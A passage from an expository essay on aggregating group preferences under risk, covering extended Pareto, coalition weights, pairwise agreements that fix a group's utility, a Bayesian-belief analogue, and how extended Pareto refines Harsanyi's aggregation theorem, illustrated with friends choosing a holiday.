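Requiring constant weights also excludes some rules that might seem fair. Suppose Ben has a twin with identical preferences, and the friends decide that each household should count once. Ann and Ben have equal weights as a pair, and so do Ann and the twin. When all three are together, Ann gets a weight of 1/2 and the brothers get 1/4 each. Every weight is positive in every coalition, yet the rule violates extended Pareto. Ann and Ben as a pair are indifferent between the sea and a 50 per cent chance of the longer trip, and the twin strictly prefers the sea, so all three together should strictly prefer the sea, but under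 the household rule they are indifferent. A rule that satisfies extended Pareto can give the brothers small weights, but it can't reduce Ben's weight relative to Ann's when his twin joins them.

### When the members are all on one line

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi show with an example that richness is necessary. In their example, three members value an outcome at 0, 1/2 and 1, which are also the values that Ben, Dan and Cal give to the mountains. Suppose Ann is not in the group, and the coalitions of the other three value the mountains as follows.

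| Coalition | Utility of the mountains |
|---|---|
| Ben and Dan | 1/4 |
| Dan and Cal | 3/4 |
| Ben and Cal | 3/8 |
| All three | 7/16 |

Each coalition values the sea at 1 minus this number, as Ben, Dan and Cal do individually. Extended Pareto holds because each union's value lies strictly between the values of the coalitions that formed it. The trio's 7/16 is between Ben's 0 and Dan and Cal's 3/4, between Dan's 1/2 and Ben and Cal's 3/8, and between Cal's 1 and Ben and Dan's 1/4.

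But the pairs' preferences require inconsistent weights. The value 1/4 gives Ben and Dan equal weights, and 3/4 gives Dan and Cal equal weights. Ben and Cal should then have equal weights too, which would put their pair at 1/2, but their value is 3/8, which requires weights of 5 and 3.

The trio has positive weights, and in fact too many of them. Different orders of merging produce different weights for the same preference.

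| Order of merging | Ben | Dan | Cal | Trio's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Dan, then Cal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7/16 |
| Dan and Cal, then Ben | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7/16 |
| Ben and Cal, then Dan | 5 | 8 | 3 | 7/16 |

Each row fits the trio and one of the pairs, but no single set of weights fits all of the coalitions. So without richness, members still have positive weights in every coalition, but a member's weight may change from one coalition to another.

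The circle of lotteries that ruled out inconsistent weights for Ann, Ben and Cal can't be used here, because it relied on moves in which one person lost, another gained and the third was indifferent. Dan's gain from any move is the average of Ben's and Cal's, so if Cal is indifferent, Ben and Dan must gain or lose together.

If Ann joins the group, the preferences in the example become impossible. Ann, Ben and Dan form a triangle, so the equal weights of Ben and Dan mean that they have the same weight relative to Ann. Ann, Dan and Cal also form a triangle, so Dan and Cal have the same weight relative to Ann. Ben and Cal therefore have equal weights, and both their pair and the trio of Ben, Cal and Dan must value the mountains at 1/2. Ann belongs to none of the coalitions in the example, but extended Pareto also applies to the larger coalitions they form with her, which is enough to determine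 their preferences.

Richness requires at least three members and at least four outcomes. With only three outcomes, two set the common scale, so each preference is a single number and the points always lie on a line. A board choosing between no investment, a small one and a large one therefore can't rely on the theorem for constant weights, however varied its members' opinions are. With four or more outcomes, richness is a weak condition. Baucells and Sarin assume that any three members have linearly independent utilities. Ben, Dan and Cal don't, but the four friends still satisfy richness because the points for Ann, Ben and Cal form a triangle.

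### The same theorem for beliefs

The proof doesn't require the points to be people's utilities. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi also apply the theorem to beliefs, with signals in place of members. A coalition of signals corresponds to learning that one of them has occurred, without learning which.

Suppose a patient has one of three illnesses, X, Y or Z. A test comes back red with probability 1/2, which means the illness is Z, amber with probability 1/4, which means it is X, or green with probability 1/4, which means it is Y. We can plot the doctor's beliefs with the probability of X on the horizontal axis and the probability of Y on the vertical axis. Red is then at (0, 0), amber at (1, 0) and green at (0, 1), the same points as Ann, Ben and Cal. A doctor who learns only that the result is not green should give X a probability of 1/3, which is the point (1/3, 0). Before any result, the doctor's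 belief should be (1/4, 1/4). Weights of 2, 1 and 1 for Ann, Ben and Cal gave the same two points, the first for Ann and Ben together and the second for all three friends. Those weights are proportional to the probabilities of the three test results.

Under Bayes' rule, the belief after "red or amber" is an average of the belief after red and the belief after amber, weighted by the probabilities of red and amber. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove a converse. Suppose there are finitely many signals, the beliefs satisfy richness, and the belief after any union of two disjoint sets of signals lies strictly between the beliefs after each set. Then some assignment of probabilities to the signals makes all the beliefs agree with Bayes' rule. This result does not need minimal agreement, because probabilities already share a scale.

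Richness matters here for the same reason as before. When there are only two states, such as rain or no rain, a belief is a single number, so all beliefs are on one line. A forecaster could put the chance of rain at 0, 1/2 and 1 after three barometer readings, and copy the other numbers from the example of Ben, Dan and Cal. Every belief would lie between the ones it should, but no probabilities for the three readings would justify them all. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi credit Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv with an earlier two-state example of this kind.

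A weaker condition applies only to the belief someone holds before receiving any signal. Van Fraassen and Halpern require this prior to be a mixture of the beliefs that might replace it, and they note that this allows Bayesian updating but doesn't require it. If the doctor applies the condition only to the three possible test results, a prior of (1/4, 1/4) satisfies it, but the condition doesn't restrict what to believe on learning "red or amber". The stronger condition covers every set of signals, much as extended Pareto covers every coalition while ordinary Pareto covers only the whole group.

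Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi adapted the proof from *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* by Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in which a physician predicts the outcome of a treatment from a database of past patients. If the belief based on two databases together is always a mixture of the beliefs based on each, with positive weight on both, and the order of the cases doesn't matter, then every case has a fixed positive weight. Billot and colleagues interpret this weight as the similarity between the past patient and the present one. As with groups, the weights are unique up to a common factor, and the result requires that the beliefs not all lie on one line. Unlike a person in a coalition, a case can appear in a database several times, and its weight is added each time. Wang's (2019) comment on the article extends the result to different cases that lead to the same belief,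 which are the counterpart of Ben and his twin.

The condition also has a version for preferences. If a physician would prefer one treatment to another based on either database alone, the physician should still prefer it based on both. This resembles the combination axiom in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Inductive Inference* (2003), an axiom that Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi identify with extended Pareto. Gilboa and Schmeidler study how someone uses past cases to rank possible events by plausibility. They show that, under mild consistency conditions, each case gives each event a fixed amount of support, and the person ranks events by their total support. In a group, the corresponding amount is w(i)u_i(x), the weighted utility that member i adds to the total for x in every coalition that includes i.

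Billot and colleagues also describe situations in which their condition is implausible. In one, people learn from the data which similarities matter, so new cases change the importance of old ones. A group would be in a similar position if new members changed how much existing members' preferences should count relative to one another, as the household rule supposes.

Another exception arises when people estimate something from the data and then reason from the estimate. Suppose one record of a coin's tosses contains ten heads and another contains ten tails. Someone who takes the observed frequency as the coin's bias would conclude from the first record that the next two tosses will both be heads, and from the second that they will both be tails. From the two records together, the same person would conclude that the coin is fair, so the chance of one head and one tail is 1/2. No mixture of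 the two separate beliefs could produce that chance, because each belief puts it at zero.

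## How many agreements between members are needed to fix the group preference?

A group of ten needs nine agreements between pairs, and the pairs must link all ten members. Ten weights have nine independent ratios, so fewer than nine agreements can never be enough. If every coalition can rank all lotteries, nine are enough because the weights are constant. Nine can also be enough when the larger coalitions start with incomplete preferences, because the pairs' agreements determine the missing ones. Baucells and Sarin assume complete preferences only for individuals and pairs, and derive them for larger coalitions.

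### Preferences with gaps

Suppose Ann and Ben have agreed only that Ann's weight should be between one and two times Ben's. Equal weights would put the pair's point at (1/2, 0), and weights of 2 and 1 would put it at (1/3, 0). The pair therefore has a segment of utilities rather than a single point, and it prefers one lottery to another only if that lottery is better under every utility on the segment. The sea is worth between 1/3 and 1/2, so the pair prefers it to a 30 per cent chance of the longer trip, and prefers a 60 per cent chance of the longer trip to the sea. The pair can't rank the sea against a 40 per cent chance, which is better at one end of the segment and worse at the other.

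Baucells and Samet represent such incomplete preferences by cones. A cone of utilities is a set of arrows that contains all positive multiples and all sums of its arrows. The common scale keeps one arrow from each direction, so in the plane a cone appears as a point, a segment or a region without dents. A complete preference is a cone with only one direction, so it appears as a point.

Extended Pareto then becomes two conditions on the cones of disjoint coalitions A and B. Let U_A + U_B be the cone of all sums of a utility from A and a utility from B. In the plane, this cone is the region covered by the segments joining A's points to B's.

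- Weak part: the union's cone lies inside U_A + U_B.
- Strict part: the union's cone also contains at least one utility in the relative interior of U_A + U_B. This means that a line from any other utility in U_A + U_B to this one can continue a little further without leaving U_A + U_B.

For Ann and Ben, the region is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and its relative interior is the segment without its ends. Their set of utilities may include Ann's own point, which gives Ben no weight, as long as it also includes a point between Ann's and Ben's. Suppose Ann is indifferent between two lotteries and Ben strictly prefers the first. Then none of the pair's utilities assigns the first a lower value and some assign it a higher one, so the pair strictly prefers it even if their set includes Ann's point.

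For a coalition with gaps in its preferences, the strict part guarantees that at least one of its utilities gives every member a positive weight. Baucells and Samet prove this by induction on the size of the coalition. They split the coalition into two smaller ones that each have such a utility, and let v be the sum of these two utilities, so v gives every member a positive weight. The strict part provides another utility, u, which belongs to the whole coalition and lies in the relative interior. The line from v to u can therefore be extended slightly past u to a point w that is still in the cone of sums, so w gives no member a negative weight. Since u lies between v and w, it is a mixture of the two, and all its weights are positive.

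### Linking everyone with pairs

Suppose again that Ann and Ben agree on weights of 2 and 1, and Ben and Cal agree on equal weights. However many utilities the trio has, each must lie on both the segment from Cal to the point for Ann and Ben and the segment from Ann to the point for Ben and Cal. These segments cross only at (1/4, 1/4), so the trio has just one utility and can rank every pair of lotteries.

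Ann and Cal don't have to agree on anything. Cal prefers the mountains to a 20 per cent chance of the longer trip and Ann prefers the lottery, so as a pair they might be unable to rank the two. When Ben joins them, the mountains are worth 1/4 to the group, so the three friends prefer them to the lottery.

Baucells and Shapley extend this result to groups of any size. Each member is a dot in a network, and a line joins any two members who have a complete preference as a pair. If the lines connect all the dots, the whole group has a complete preference and every member has a positive weight. The smallest network that connects n dots is a spanning tree, which has no closed loops and always has n − 1 lines, so n − 1 agreements are enough. Any extra line would create a loop, and by the no-arbitrage condition the existing agreements already determine what that pair must agree on. If a line is removed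 from the tree, the network splits into two parts and the weight of one part relative to the other is no longer fixed.

We can find the weights by giving one member a weight of 1 and multiplying the ratios along the path from that member to each of the others. These weights also apply to every smaller coalition if every pair has a complete preference, as Baucells and Sarin assume. Even then, only n − 1 of the pairs need to work out their preferences.

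The result requires the utilities of any three members to be linearly independent, so no three members' points can lie on one line. This non-degeneracy condition is stricter than richness. It fails for Ben, Dan and Cal, who value the mountains at 0, 1/2 and 1. Suppose Ben and Dan agree on 1/4, Dan and Cal agree on 3/4, and Ben and Cal reach no agreement. The trio's value must lie between 1/4 and Cal's 1, and also between Ben's 0 and 3/4. These ranges overlap from 1/4 to 3/4, and extended Pareto allows the trio to have every utility in the overlap. The trio might then be unable to rank the mountains against a coin toss between the longer trip and no holiday, even though two agreements link all three people.

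### Reaching an agreement

Baucells and Sarin's two people who value an outcome at 0.25 and 0.45, and settle on 0.35 as a pair, belong to a group of three. The third person values the outcome at 0.35. The first person's share of the pair's weight is the distance from the agreed value to the second person's value, divided by the distance between the two individual values:

(0.45 − 0.35) / (0.45 − 0.25) = 1/2

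The first and third people agree on 0.30, so the first person's share is (0.35 − 0.30) / (0.35 − 0.25), which is again 1/2. All three people therefore have equal weights, and the group's utility is the average of their utilities. The second and third people never negotiate, but any complete preference they have as a pair must assign the outcome a value of 0.40.

The formula works only for an outcome that the two sides value differently. If the third person had negotiated with the first two as a pair, they would have needed to discuss a different outcome, because both sides already valued this one at 0.35.

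People can also negotiate about importance weights or prices, which are more familiar than probabilities. Baucells and Sarin describe two people who judge projects by money, environmental impact, and health and safety. For the first, the environment has an importance of 0.35 out of 1, and improving it from its worst level to its best is worth 80.5 units of money. For the second, the figures are 0.30 and 53.8. They could agree on an importance of 0.342 or on a price of 74.4 for the improvement, and either agreement would give the first person a weight of about 0.84 and the second about 0.16.

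Different pairs can discuss different criteria. In another of Baucells and Sarin's examples, four people agree on how well each option does on three criteria but disagree about how important the criteria are.

| | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Person's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3/2 |
| Person 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/4 |
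| Person 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3/4 |
| Group | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.371 | |

Persons 1 and 2 agree on 0.22 for the first criterion, which is three fifths of the way from 0.1 to 0.3, so their weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. Persons 1 and 3 agree on 0.12 for the same criterion, which gives a ratio of 4 to 1. Persons 3 and 4 discuss the third criterion instead and agree on 0.25, which gives a ratio of 1 to 3. If person 1's weight is set to 1, person 3's weight is 1/4 and person 4's is 1/4 × 3 = 3/4. These three agreements determine the importance of every criterion to the group, including the second, which nobody discussed.

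In theory, any spanning tree of agreements is enough. Baucells and Sarin leave it as an empirical question whether the choice of pairs affects the resulting weights. The choice does affect how errors build up. If ten people negotiate in a chain and every ratio is 10 per cent too high, the ratio between the two ends will be about 2.4 times what it should be. If the other nine all negotiate with the same person, no two people are more than two agreements apart, so errors compound less. But that person takes part in every negotiation and could gain weight relative to everyone else by bargaining hard.

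### Agreements among larger coalitions

Some groups reach agreement in committees of three or four without settling anything between pairs. Baucells and Samet prove that if two coalitions share at least one member and both have complete preferences, their union also has a complete preference. We can therefore build a complete preference for a whole group by linking coalitions that share members.

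A shared member lets us put two coalitions' weights on the same scale. Suppose three people have weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the third also belongs to a coalition with a fourth person, whose weight there is three times the third's. The four people then have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 3. This works only because the shared member's weight is positive in both coalitions. If it were zero in either, we couldn't convert one coalition's weights into the other's.

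Baucells and Samet illustrate the result with seven people and four coalitions, which they write as 123, 234, 356 and 47. The first three all include person 3, and 47 shares person 4 with 234, so the four coalitions are linked. If each has a complete preference, then so do all seven people together. For example, suppose the weights are in these ratios:

- 2 to 1 to 1 in 123
- 1 to 1 to 3 in 234
- 1 to 2 to 2 in 356
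- 3 to 1 in 47

The weights of persons 1 to 7 are then 2, 1, 1, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The same weights apply to the union of any linked coalitions on the list, such as 12356. Baucells and Shapley's result doesn't apply here because 47 is the only pair known to have a complete preference.

In return, Baucells and Samet need a stronger assumption, the condition of individual prospects, under which each member has a pair of lotteries between which only that member has a preference. This holds if there is a prize for each member that only that member cares about. If all the prizes are sums of money, the condition requires more prizes than people and sufficiently varied attitudes to risk.

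Without individual prospects, the result can fail even if no three members' points lie on one line. Baucells and Samet show this with a diagram of four people, and a similar example uses Ann, Ben, Cal and Eve. Suppose Eve finds the sea and the mountains each as good as the longer trip, so her point is (1, 1). The four friends' points are then the corners of a square, and Eve's utility is Ben's plus Cal's minus Ann's.

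Ann and Ben have equal weights as a pair, at (1/2, 0). Ben, Cal and Eve have equal weights as a trio, at (2/3, 2/3). Although Ben belongs to both coalitions, these agreements don't fix the group's weights if the other pairs have agreed on nothing. The group's utilities must lie on the segment from Ann to (2/3, 2/3), and inside the triangle with corners at (1/2, 0), Cal and Eve. This leaves every point from (1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 2/3), and equal weights for all four friends would give just one of them, (1/2, 1/2). Extended Pareto lets the group keep all of these points, and if it does, it can't rank the sea against a 40 per cent chance of the longer trip.

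By Baucells and Shapley's result, the four people would have had a complete group preference if the agreements had been between Ann and Ben, Ben and Cal, and Cal and Eve. The trio's agreement fixes less than two pairwise agreements would, because it doesn't determine what Ben and Cal, or Cal and Eve, prefer as a pair.

### Can pairs be expected to agree?

Baucells and Shapley describe a pair's complete preference as an interpersonal comparison of utility units. Extended Pareto allows Ann and Ben any positive weights, and their individual preferences give no reason to choose one comparison over another.

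Baucells and Sarin acknowledge that their method can't entirely avoid comparing different people's utilities. They argue that it makes the comparisons easier, because only two people need to make one at a time, and they can do so indirectly by compromising on something concrete. For example, a marketing department might be willing to pay ten million dollars to launch a product six months earlier, and a research department only five million. If they settle on eight million, they have compared their utilities without discussing them.

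Such a compromise may only reflect who bargained harder, and it can affect people who took no part in it. Suppose Ben gives in to Ann and accepts a weight ratio of 4 to 1 in her favor instead of 2 to 1. If Ben and Cal keep equal weights, Cal's weight relative to Ann's is also halved, and Ann's share of the trio's total weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Some pairs won't reach an agreement. Baucells and Sarin mention a real decision about a new product in which marketing wanted an early launch and research wanted better features, and the presence of the division's vice president made it much easier to agree. They also suggest that a partial agreement may be enough to rule out many options. Suppose Ann and Ben agree only that the ratio of their weights is between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1, while Ben and Cal have equal weights. The trio's utilities then lie between (1/4, 1/4) and (1/3, 1/3). At worst, the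 three friends can't rank the sea against a chance of the longer trip when that chance is between 25 and 33 per cent, but they can rank it against any other chance.

### Members who are undecided themselves

Individual preferences can also be incomplete. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give each individual a set of utilities and connect society to individuals without using coalitions. If society weakly prefers x to y whenever everyone does, then, under a technical condition, each of society's utilities is a weighted sum of one utility from each person's set. No weight is negative, but some can be zero. Society's preference can be complete even when no member's is.

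A person's weight may also vary within a single social preference. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, the second of two people is undecided between two utilities. One of society's utilities gives a weight of 3/4 to the first person and 1/4 to the second person's first utility. Another gives 1/4 to the first person and 3/4 to the second person's second utility. Society doesn't use the same weights with the second person's two utilities swapped, so the weights can't be chosen separately from the utilities.

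Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a condition for cases in which some people have no opinion. Suppose some people strictly prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare them. The usual Pareto condition doesn't apply, yet nobody considers B at least as good as A. The new condition requires that society not consider B at least as good either. If all of the members' utilities also rank some pair of outcomes strictly in the same order, then whichever utility is chosen from each person's set, society must have a utility that is a weighted sum of the chosen ones. Society therefore can't discard a utility that everyone shares, although Danan and colleagues' condition allows it to.

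Some members' weights can still be zero. For example, a society that copies Ann's preference, and leaves unranked any pair she doesn't rank, satisfies both conditions because Ann shares any preference that everyone holds. If society also had to strictly prefer x to y whenever everyone weakly prefers x and someone strictly prefers it, Baucells and Samet's argument about the line through u would apply here too, and at least one of society's utilities would give everyone a positive weight.

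In *Partial utilitarianism*, Danan (2021) looks for a single rule that covers every combination of members' sets of utilities and compares two options using only the utilities people assign to those two. Unless it is always indifferent, such a rule can't both satisfy the Pareto condition and give society a vN-M preference. If society's preferences may be incomplete, the rule can use a fixed set of possible weights and prefer one option to another only when that option ranks higher under all of those weights, whichever utilities are taken from the members' sets. This set of weights, too, may include weights of zero.

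## What does extended Pareto add to Harsanyi's theorem?

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem shows that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and a strong enough Pareto condition guarantees that at least one set of positive weights represents the group's preference. But several sets of weights can often represent the same preference, including some that give certain members no weight. Extended Pareto adds the preferences of smaller coalitions, and these can determine which set the group is using.

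### One preference for the whole group

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, needed no coalitions between the individual and the whole group. The theorem takes one profile, meaning a fixed list of vN-M preferences with one for each member, and one vN-M preference for the group. A single condition connects them, Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. As Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the result, whichever vN-M utilities represent these preferences, there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that

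U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

for every lottery x. The constant b has no effect on the ranking. The weights a₁ to aₙ can be positive, negative or zero.

To see why, give one outcome the utility 0 for everyone and picture each utility as an arrow again. All sums and multiples of the members' arrows, positive and negative, form a line, a plane or a larger flat space through the origin. If the group's arrow stuck out of this space, its part at right angles to the space would be a move at right angles to every member's arrow but not to the group's. A small multiple of that move leads from one lottery to another, and every member would be indifferent between the two while the group was not. So the group's arrow must lie in the flat space and is therefore a weighted sum of the members' arrows.

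Pareto indifference is a weak requirement. Suppose that Ben, who cares only about the sea, and Cal, who cares only about the mountains, are the only members. Pareto indifference requires only that the group's utility be a weighted sum of theirs, so that the group values the longer trip at the sum of its values for the sea and the mountains. Both weights could be −1, which would reverse every preference Ben and Cal share.

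Once Ann joins, Pareto indifference no longer constrains the group's preferences. The three friends' expected utilities together determine the probability of every outcome, so all three are indifferent between two lotteries only if the lotteries are identical. For example, the group could value the sea at −2, the mountains at 5 and the longer trip at 1, with weights of −2 each for Ann and Ben and 5 for Cal.

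Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, describes the theorem as one of three arguments that Harsanyi gave for utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the greatest total or average welfare. Negative weights are an obvious obstacle to that use. (Another is whether vN-M utilities measure welfare, which the theorem itself leaves open.)

### From indifference to positive weights

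Stronger Pareto conditions restrict the signs of the weights. In each row of the table, at least one set of weights with the stated signs represents the group's preference.

| Condition | Requirement | Extra assumption | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If all members are indifferent, so is the group | None | Any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | If all weakly prefer x to y, so does the group | None | None negative |
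| Weak Pareto | If all strictly prefer x to y, so does the group | Minimal agreement | None negative, at least one positive |
| Strict Pareto | If all weakly prefer x to y and someone strictly does, the group strictly prefers x | Minimal agreement | All positive |
| Strong Pareto | Pareto indifference and strict Pareto together | None | All positive |

De Meyer and Mongin prove all of these results with variations on their geometric argument for two coalitions. Each condition keeps the flat space of possible utility changes out of some region. For Pareto indifference, the region contains only changes in which every member's utility stays the same and the group's falls. For Pareto weak preference, it also contains changes in which some members gain, none loses and the group's utility falls. Strong Pareto adds changes in which some members gain, none loses and the group's utility stays the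 same. A larger forbidden region leaves fewer possible positions for the flat space, and so fewer possible signs for the weights.

Weak Pareto and strict Pareto need minimal agreement because otherwise they may never apply, as when two members have exactly opposite preferences. With minimal agreement, strict Pareto implies Pareto indifference. Suppose every member is indifferent between x and y, but the group strictly prefers y. If we mix x with a small chance of the agreed better lottery, and y with the same chance of the agreed worse one, every member strictly prefers the mixture containing x. But if the chance is small enough, the group still prefers the mixture containing y, which violates strict Pareto.

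These results took several decades to establish in full. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the condition of individual prospects. D'Aspremont and Mongin recount in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that Domotor in 1979 and Border in 1981 showed that the proof did not need this condition. Harsanyi also suggested in 1955 that strong Pareto would make the weights positive. De Meyer and Mongin think Domotor was probably the first to attempt a complete account of the weights' signs. They credit Fishburn with the result for Pareto weak preference in 1984, and Weymark with the results for weak and strong Pareto when there are finitely many outcomes.

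The weighted-sum result still holds approximately when the group slightly violates the Pareto conditions. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets a group prefer y to x by up to a fixed amount, ε, when every member weakly prefers x to y. Some weighted sum with no negative weights is then always within ε/2 of the group's utility.

For example, suppose that Ben and Cal as a pair value the sea at 0.5, the mountains at 0.6 and the longer trip at 1. Ben and Cal are each indifferent between a coin toss between the sea and the mountains and one between the longer trip and no holiday. But the pair values the first toss at 0.55 and the second at 0.5. This violation of 0.05 is the largest possible given the pair's utilities. If we weight Ben's utility by 0.45 and Cal's by 0.55, then add a constant of 0.025, the result differs from the pair's utility by exactly 0.025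 at every outcome.

Positive weights are less robust. In one of Nascimento's examples, the group satisfies a natural approximate version of strong Pareto. The weighted sum stays within the permitted distance of the group's utility if a member's weight is zero, but any positive weight takes it outside. A stronger condition than this version of strong Pareto is needed to guarantee positive weights in the approximate case.

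### Different weights for the same preference

Even when strong Pareto holds exactly, it guarantees only that some set of positive weights fits the group's preference. Other sets, including some with zero or negative weights, may fit equally well. Mongin and Pivato point to the simplest case, in which two members have identical utilities. If Ben and his twin are two such members and make up the whole group, weights of 1/2 and 1/2 give the same group preference as 1 and 0, or 3 and −2.

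The problem can also arise when all the members have different preferences. Suppose Eve joins Ann, Ben and Cal, and values the sea, the mountains and the longer trip at 1 each. If Ann, Ben, Cal and Eve have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 2, the group's point is (1/2, 1/2). But at every outcome, Ann's utility plus Eve's equals Ben's plus Cal's. So subtracting an amount from both Ann's and Eve's weights and adding it to both Ben's and Cal's doesn't change the group's preference. All of the following weights put the group at (1/2, 1/2).

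| Ann | Ben | Cal | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

So someone who knows only the four individual preferences and the group's preference can't tell whether the group counts everyone, averages Ann and Eve, or averages Ben and Cal. Strong Pareto doesn't help, even if the group in fact averages Ben and Cal and ignores the other two. To show that the group ignores Ann, we would need a pair of lotteries that matters to Ann and leaves the others indifferent. No such pair exists, because whenever Ben and Cal are indifferent, Eve loses exactly as much as Ann gains. For example, Ann gains 0.5 and Eve loses 0.5 if the group chooses a toss between the longer trip and no holiday over a toss between the sea and the mountains.

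Mongin and Pivato note that the weights are unique only if no member's utility is a combination of the others'. D'Aspremont and Mongin therefore recommend the individual prospects condition as the remedy, but it restricts which preferences the members can have, and it rules out the preferences of these four friends.

Karni and Weymark (2024) keep to a single group preference and add an axiom of impartiality. The axiom requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences between them and everyone else is indifferent. With Harsanyi's axioms, this leads to relative utilitarianism, which scales each person's utility from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, then adds the utilities with equal weights.

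For the four friends, impartiality makes the group indifferent between the sea and the mountains, where Ben and Cal disagree, and between the two coin tosses, where Ann and Eve disagree. The group's point must therefore be (1/2, 1/2). Equal weights produce this point, but so do weights of 2, 1, 1 and 2 for Ann, Ben, Cal and Eve. There is no pair of lotteries on which Ann and Ben disagree while Cal and Eve are indifferent, so the axiom cannot be used to compare Ann's weight with Ben's.

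### What the coalitions reveal

For a given set of individual preferences, extended Pareto allows the whole group the same preferences as strong Pareto does. We already know that extended Pareto implies strong Pareto. Conversely, if the group's preference satisfies strong Pareto, a sum of the members' utilities with positive weights represents it. If we use the same weights to sum the members' utilities in every smaller coalition, the resulting rule satisfies extended Pareto.

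The choice of weights doesn't affect the whole group's preference, but it matters for the coalitions, because a person's weight appears in every coalition that includes that person. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi point to this as the difference from Harsanyi's theorem. The table shows the points that three possible sets of weights produce.

| Coalition | Weights 2, 1, 1, 2 | Weights 1, 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 2, 1 |
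|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | (1/3, 0) | (1/2, 0) | (2/3, 0) |
| Ben and Cal | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Cal and Eve | (2/3, 1) | (1/2, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| Ann and Eve | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Ann, Ben and Cal | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/3, 1/3) | (2/5, 2/5) |
| All four | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Three pairs are enough to find the weights. If the pair Ann and Ben is at (1/3, 0), Ann has twice Ben's weight. If the pair Ben and Cal is at (1/2, 1/2), they have equal weights. If the pair Cal and Eve is at (2/3, 1), Eve has twice Cal's weight. Ann, Ben, Cal and Eve then have weights 2, 1, 1 and 2.

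If we already know the whole group's preference, a single pair's preference can be enough. The point (1/2, 1/2) requires Ann and Eve to have equal weights, and Ben and Cal to have equal weights, so we only need the ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's. Ann and Ben's preference as a pair gives us that ratio, and so does Cal and Eve's. Ben and Cal's doesn't help, because it is the same for every set of weights in the table.

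Checking smaller coalitions can also show that a rule ignores someone. Suppose that any coalition containing both Ben and Cal averages their utilities and ignores everyone else. As we have seen, the preference of all four friends then satisfies strong Pareto. But the rule also puts Ann, Ben and Cal at (1/2, 1/2), so the trio is indifferent between the two coin tosses. This violates the strict part of extended Pareto, which requires the trio to prefer the toss between the longer trip and no holiday, because Ann strictly prefers it and Ben and Cal as a pair are indifferent. Strong Pareto does not rule out the same indifference in the group of four, because Eve's preference is the opposite of Ann's.

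### Is it reasonable to give every coalition a preference?

Harsanyi's theorem requires one preference in addition to those of the individuals, which is the preference of the whole group. For a group of ten, extended Pareto requires 1,013 additional preferences, one for each coalition of two or more. Mongin and Pivato call Harsanyi's axioms "two bread-and-butter assumptions of economics", a description that is hard to apply to the assumption that every coalition has a preference.

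In a small committee, any few members could meet and work out a joint position, so the demand at least makes sense. It also takes less work than the number of subgroups suggests, because Baucells and Shapley showed that nine linked pairs can be enough.

A committee that decides only as a whole might have no views about what Ann and Ben would want as a pair. Dhillon's interpretation is that the pair's preference is what the committee would choose if everyone else were indifferent. Suppose Cal and Eve didn't mind where they went, and the four friends had to choose between the sea and a 40 per cent chance of the longer trip. With weights of 2, 1, 1 and 2, they would choose the chance of the longer trip, because the sea is worth only 1/3 to Ann and Ben as a pair. With equal weights, they would choose the sea. This interpretation requires the committee to have a rule for preferences that its members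 don't actually hold, which goes beyond Harsanyi's single profile.

In a federation, some coalitions already exist. Suppose Ann and Ben form one state, Cal and Eve form another, and the only coalitions with preferences are the two states and the federation. The states are at (1/3, 0) and (2/3, 1), and the federation is at (1/2, 1/2), halfway between them, so the states have equal weight. Within the states, Ann has twice Ben's weight and Eve has twice Cal's, so the four weights are again 2, 1, 1 and 2. These three coalition preferences are enough to determine the weights, whereas extended Pareto requires eleven for four people.

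This depends on where the borders are. If Ann and Eve formed one state and Ben and Cal the other, both states could be at (1/2, 1/2). The federation would then also be at (1/2, 1/2), whatever the weights of the two states.

Extended Pareto also covers coalitions that cross state borders, which makes it much harder for staged voting to satisfy. Suppose nine voters in three states choose between x and y. Two states vote 2 to 1 for x, and the third votes 3 to 0 for y. Most of the states prefer x, although five of the nine voters prefer y. The states disagree, so if only states counted as coalitions, extended Pareto wouldn't determine which option the country should prefer.

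Now suppose that every other coalition smaller than the whole country also decides by majority. A coalition of three voters who prefer y and two who prefer x then prefers y. The remaining four voters split evenly, so they are indifferent. The strict part of extended Pareto therefore requires the country to strictly prefer y, but it prefers x. A direct vote of all nine would avoid this violation because the margins of separate coalitions add up, but majority voting still fails the vN-M axioms.

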